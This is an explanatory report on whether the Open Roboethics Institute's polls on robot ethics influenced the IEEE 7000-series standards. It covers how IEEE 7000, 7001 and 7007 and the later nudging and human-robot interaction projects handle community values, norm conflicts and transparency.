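ORI treated its polls as evidence for whoever makes the decision, not as binding votes. In 2015 it concluded from its results that more public engagement was needed to support democratic decisions about weapons, and Millar and Moon expressly declined to say whether autonomous weapons are permissible. This position is reasonable and fits the committee's request for an explicit rationale, since a designer could reject the majority's view but would have to explain why. It does less to justify the advice to put the larger groups' values first, because that advice gives the majority more than an advisory role.

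A stronger argument for polling is that it is often better than letting designers settle the conflict by their own values or their client's, usually with no record of the choice. Anyone can examine a published poll and criticise its questions, as Millar and Moon did.

By 2019 the IEEE had changed the advice considerably. The First Edition's recommendation on norm conflicts no longer mentions larger stakeholder groups. It advises developers to find out how people resolve such conflicts and expect machines to resolve them. This gives research like ORI's a clearer purpose than it had in 2016. But the committee also applied its limits on local norms to these conflicts, so designers might have to persuade a community to accept a system that puts humanitarian principles above racist or sexist local practices.

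The committee also became more specific about whom to ask. It recommended that a system that detects a conflict consult community representatives, such as "randomly sampled crowdsourced members or elected officials", as well as outside evaluators. Random sampling would reduce the self-selection that weakened ORI's polls, though people still choose whether to join a crowdsourcing panel. Elected officials have a democratic mandate, but it rarely covers questions such as whether a care robot should give an alcoholic a drink on request.

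## Did ORI's work reach the IEEE 7000-series standards?

There is no evidence that ORI's work reached these standards. No known document shows that Moon, Van der Loos, Millar or Rismani was in the working group for any of them, and the standards closest to ORI's interests seem to have other origins. At least one other member of the Embedding Values committee did go on to help write a standard, so committee members could move into standards work.

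### How the IEEE makes a standard

An IEEE standard starts when somebody, often a committee, sees a gap and submits a project authorisation request describing what the new standard would cover. A standards committee in one of the IEEE's technical societies sponsors the project, and the Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association must approve it. The working group then drafts the text, a balloting group votes and comments on the draft, and the IEEE publishes the final version once the board has approved it.

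IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, took just over five years from project approval to publication. IEEE (2021) dates the project's approval to 30 June 2016, the board's approval of the text to 16 June 2021 and publication to 15 September 2021. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna and the working group's vice-chair, describes this work in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022). The group surveyed its members twice about what they expected from the standard, and she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, control over data, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. After the 2018 draft was tested in case studies, the group spent two years revising it and answered over a thousand comments from three ballots. Of the 77 people who cast ballots, 93% accepted the text.

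A published standard is still voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires it (Winfield and Studley, 2023, *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*).

The IEEE approved the P7000 project less than three months after the Global Initiative began, and more than five months before the Initiative published version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The published chapter on embedding values therefore came too late to have prompted P7000, but early enough to influence its drafting. Version 1 calls P7000 the first standards project "inspired by" the Initiative and names two more, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy.

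### Were any ORI members in the working groups?

The Initiative had a committee of its own for standards, but version 1 lists no ORI member on it.

The participant list in IEEE 7000's front matter, reproduced in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), includes the 43 people who belonged to the working group when the standard was completed and the 77 balloters. Moon, Van der Loos, Millar and Rismani are not among them. Spiekermann counts 154 experts who were involved at some point, so someone could have attended early meetings and left without being listed.

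The evidence on IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7007 is weaker because it comes from papers about the two standards, whose authors may be only part of each working group. The paper *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) has thirteen authors, and *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023), which describes IEEE 7007, has eleven. None of the four ORI members is among them. Nor are they among the officers of the 7007 group named in IEEE RAS's *RAS Standard Receives IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award*.

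IEEE 7010, the standard on human well-being, has a clear connection to *Ethically Aligned Design*. *IEEE 7010* (2020), a review of the standard, states that its authors belonged to both the working group and the committee behind that document's well-being chapter. John Havens, the Initiative's executive director, was the group's first chair, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017). This documented overlap involves people outside ORI, but it does not rule out an ORI member elsewhere in the group.

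Moon's committee also overlapped with the standards work, but not through ORI. Alan Winfield, a member in 2016, is the lead author of the paper on P7001. Eleanor Watson, a co-author, is almost certainly the Nell Watson who sat on the committee. An Eleanor Watson also voted on IEEE 7000.

Several volunteers worked on more than one standard, but ORI's members do not appear among them. Zvikomborero Murahwi was secretary of the 7000 group and co-wrote the paper on 7007. Rod Muttram and Mark Underwood belonged to the 7000 group and co-wrote the paper on P7001.

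### IEEE 7000 and the values of a community

Like the Embedding Values chapter, IEEE 7000 starts with the community a system will enter. It requires an organisation to consider the values of the culture where it will deploy the system. Spiekermann writes that products should be "compatible with the ethical values of the communities" that use them, and the committee had also preferred the term compatibility.

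The standard has four main processes:

1. The organisation works out how people will use the system and explores the context.
2. It elicits values from stakeholders and ranks them.
3. It turns the ranked values into ethical requirements.
4. It designs the system to reduce the risk of failing those requirements.

A fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside the other four and covers how the organisation records and shares what it has done. A company building a care robot for Emma, the alcoholic patient in ORI's poll, might hear from patients, relatives and nurses that both independence and health matter. It would have to rank these values and turn them into requirements, such as that the robot must explain any refusal. A reviewer could then trace that requirement back to the value behind it.

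This is more practical than anything in the 2016 chapter, but it does not solve the problem the committee left open of how a machine itself could apply norms. In IEEE 7000, people do the ethical reasoning during design. The working group decided early that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, and it applies to all kinds of products and services.

IEEE 7000's method of finding out people's values also differs from ORI's open polls. The organisation works with "selected stakeholders" and uses three ethical theories to draw out values that people might not mention unprompted. Utilitarianism covers the system's good and bad consequences, virtue ethics covers its effects on people's character, and duty ethics covers the principles they feel bound by. Spiekermann adds that organisations should consult the ethical traditions of local cultures, including spiritual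 ones. A project team could also use a public poll, but it would probably learn more about a particular product from a small group of well-chosen stakeholders. However, there is a risk in letting the organisation choose whom to ask.

According to Spiekermann, the starting point in 2016 was her textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*. It already drew on participatory design, in which future users help design a system, and on value sensitive design, a method for considering stakeholders' values throughout a project. She credits value sensitive design for the group's decision to explore values from the bottom up instead of starting from a fixed list. In the Business Wire announcement, she says that value-based engineering, her term for the approach, is "at the heart" of the standard.

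Spiekermann was vice-chair and wrote the first draft, and nobody in ORI has a comparable claim to have shaped the standard, though she has an interest in presenting it as an application of her method. The older methods she names also explain its resemblance to the chapter well enough, since engineers had been asking stakeholders about their values long before 2016.

The published standard contains little evidence that ORI's work reached it. The standard lists "ethically aligned design" among its keywords, and the working group thanks Havens for his contributions. Its front matter and introduction do not mention ORI or the Embedding Values committee, and neither does Spiekermann's account of its origins. If the standard cites ORI's polls, it would do so in the bibliography in its last annex.

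### IEEE 7007 and a vocabulary for norms

IEEE 7007 is closer to the committee's problem of representing norms in a computer. It is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Engineers can use it as a shared dictionary, and programs can reason with it because its definitions are written in logic.

The ontology's part on norms and ethical principles describes an agent, such as a robot, that recognises a situation and chooses a plan from a repertoire. An ethical theory can limit the repertoire, and the plan's actions should satisfy the norms the theory prescribes. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a care robot that may choose only plans consistent with medical duties. The ontology also allows for communities and companies to influence which norms apply, because people follow different social rules at home and at work. A separate part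 provides terms for detecting norm violations and deciding who is responsible.

This fits the committee's view that norms depend on the community and the task. The ontology has a category for ethical dilemmas, including conflicts between two norms, which resemble moral overload. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles an ORI poll question, a robot caring for an older person accepts the person's refusal to take medicine because of the principle of autonomy.

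But a conflict between autonomy and health is one of the most familiar problems in medical ethics, so anyone writing about care robots would probably think of it. IEEE 7007 extends an earlier standard, IEEE 1872, which defined basic terms in robotics in 2015, and its most general categories resemble those of several existing ontologies.

A designer could use IEEE 7007 to record that a community expects a robot to respect a refusal. However, the standard does not specify what counts as ethical behaviour in a given situation, so the designer would first have to find out whether the community expects this. Polls like ORI's could supply some of this information, although the standard does not depend on them.

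The working group's account, *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues, 2021), includes *Ethically Aligned Design* in a list of ethical frameworks. The list also includes guidelines from the EU and the OECD, and the 2019 recommendations of the UN panel on digital cooperation, which Moon had advised. The account does not single out the Embedding Values chapter and cites nothing by ORI.

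### IEEE 7001 and the black box

IEEE 7001, on transparency, contains the closest match to specific proposals in the chapter. It covers both robots that explain their behavior and black-box recorders. Winfield and colleagues explain how the draft standard turned ideas like these into verifiable requirements.

The draft defines up to five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 requires a manual that sets out how a robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 3 requires the robot to be able to answer "why did you just do that?" For investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, and level 4 requires a log that includes the reasons for the robot's main decisions. A system complies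 if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so readers learn very little from a claim of compliance that doesn't give the level reached for each group.

In the standard's statement of purpose, IEEE (2022) cites *Ethically Aligned Design* and presents the standard as a response to a recommendation in the general principles section, which Moon's committee did not write. Winfield may have had more influence on the recorder. He served on that committee and has since co-written a draft open standard for an "ethical black box" in social robots. The committee could plausibly have influenced a standard this way, but through Winfield's work rather than ORI's.

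ORI would have welcomed the inclusion of bystanders, although the standard addresses only their need for information about robots and gives them no say in what robots do. Winfield and colleagues do argue that people need a basic understanding of the technology for public debate, and suggest panel debates and science cafés to provide it.

### Where the standards stand now

Of the standards and projects that deal with robots or with eliciting values, these are the most relevant to ORI's interests:

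| Number | Subject | Project approved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | June 2016 | Published September 2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | By December 2016 | Published March 2022 |
| 7007 | Ontology for ethical robots | May 2017 | Published November 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by machines | June 2017 | In development |
| P7017 | Human-robot interaction and governance | December 2022 | In development |
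| P7027 | Safety and trust in relationships with robots | June 2026 | In development |

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022. The IEEE 7007 working group also has a project, P7007.1, which IEEE (2021) describes as an ontology of the risks of AI systems.

P7008 has been in development for more than nine years. The IEEE's 2017 announcement of the standard defined nudges as open or hidden suggestions meant to influence people's behaviour or emotions. One of ORI's respondents proposed a care robot with "caring rhetoric", which would be nudging its owner by that definition. Under its current scope, the *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* would require organisations to produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm.

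P7017 deals with socially assistive robots, which help people through social interaction. According to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Design-Centered Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) and Governance*, P7017 will cover ways to measure how design practices, including value-sensitive design, affect the governance of these robots. In February 2025 the group's chair told IEEE that members were still compiling a glossary and use cases. The chair traced the project to Japanese research on healthcare robots and listed members from 14 countries and territories, which did not include Canada, where ORI is based.

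The IEEE approved P7027, *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, on 4 June 2026. It covers robots that people live with or meet repeatedly, at home, in schools and in care. The risks it lists include emotional dependency and confusion between the roles of a robot and a human caregiver. IEEE working groups are open to volunteers, so ORI's members could still join the P7027 group.
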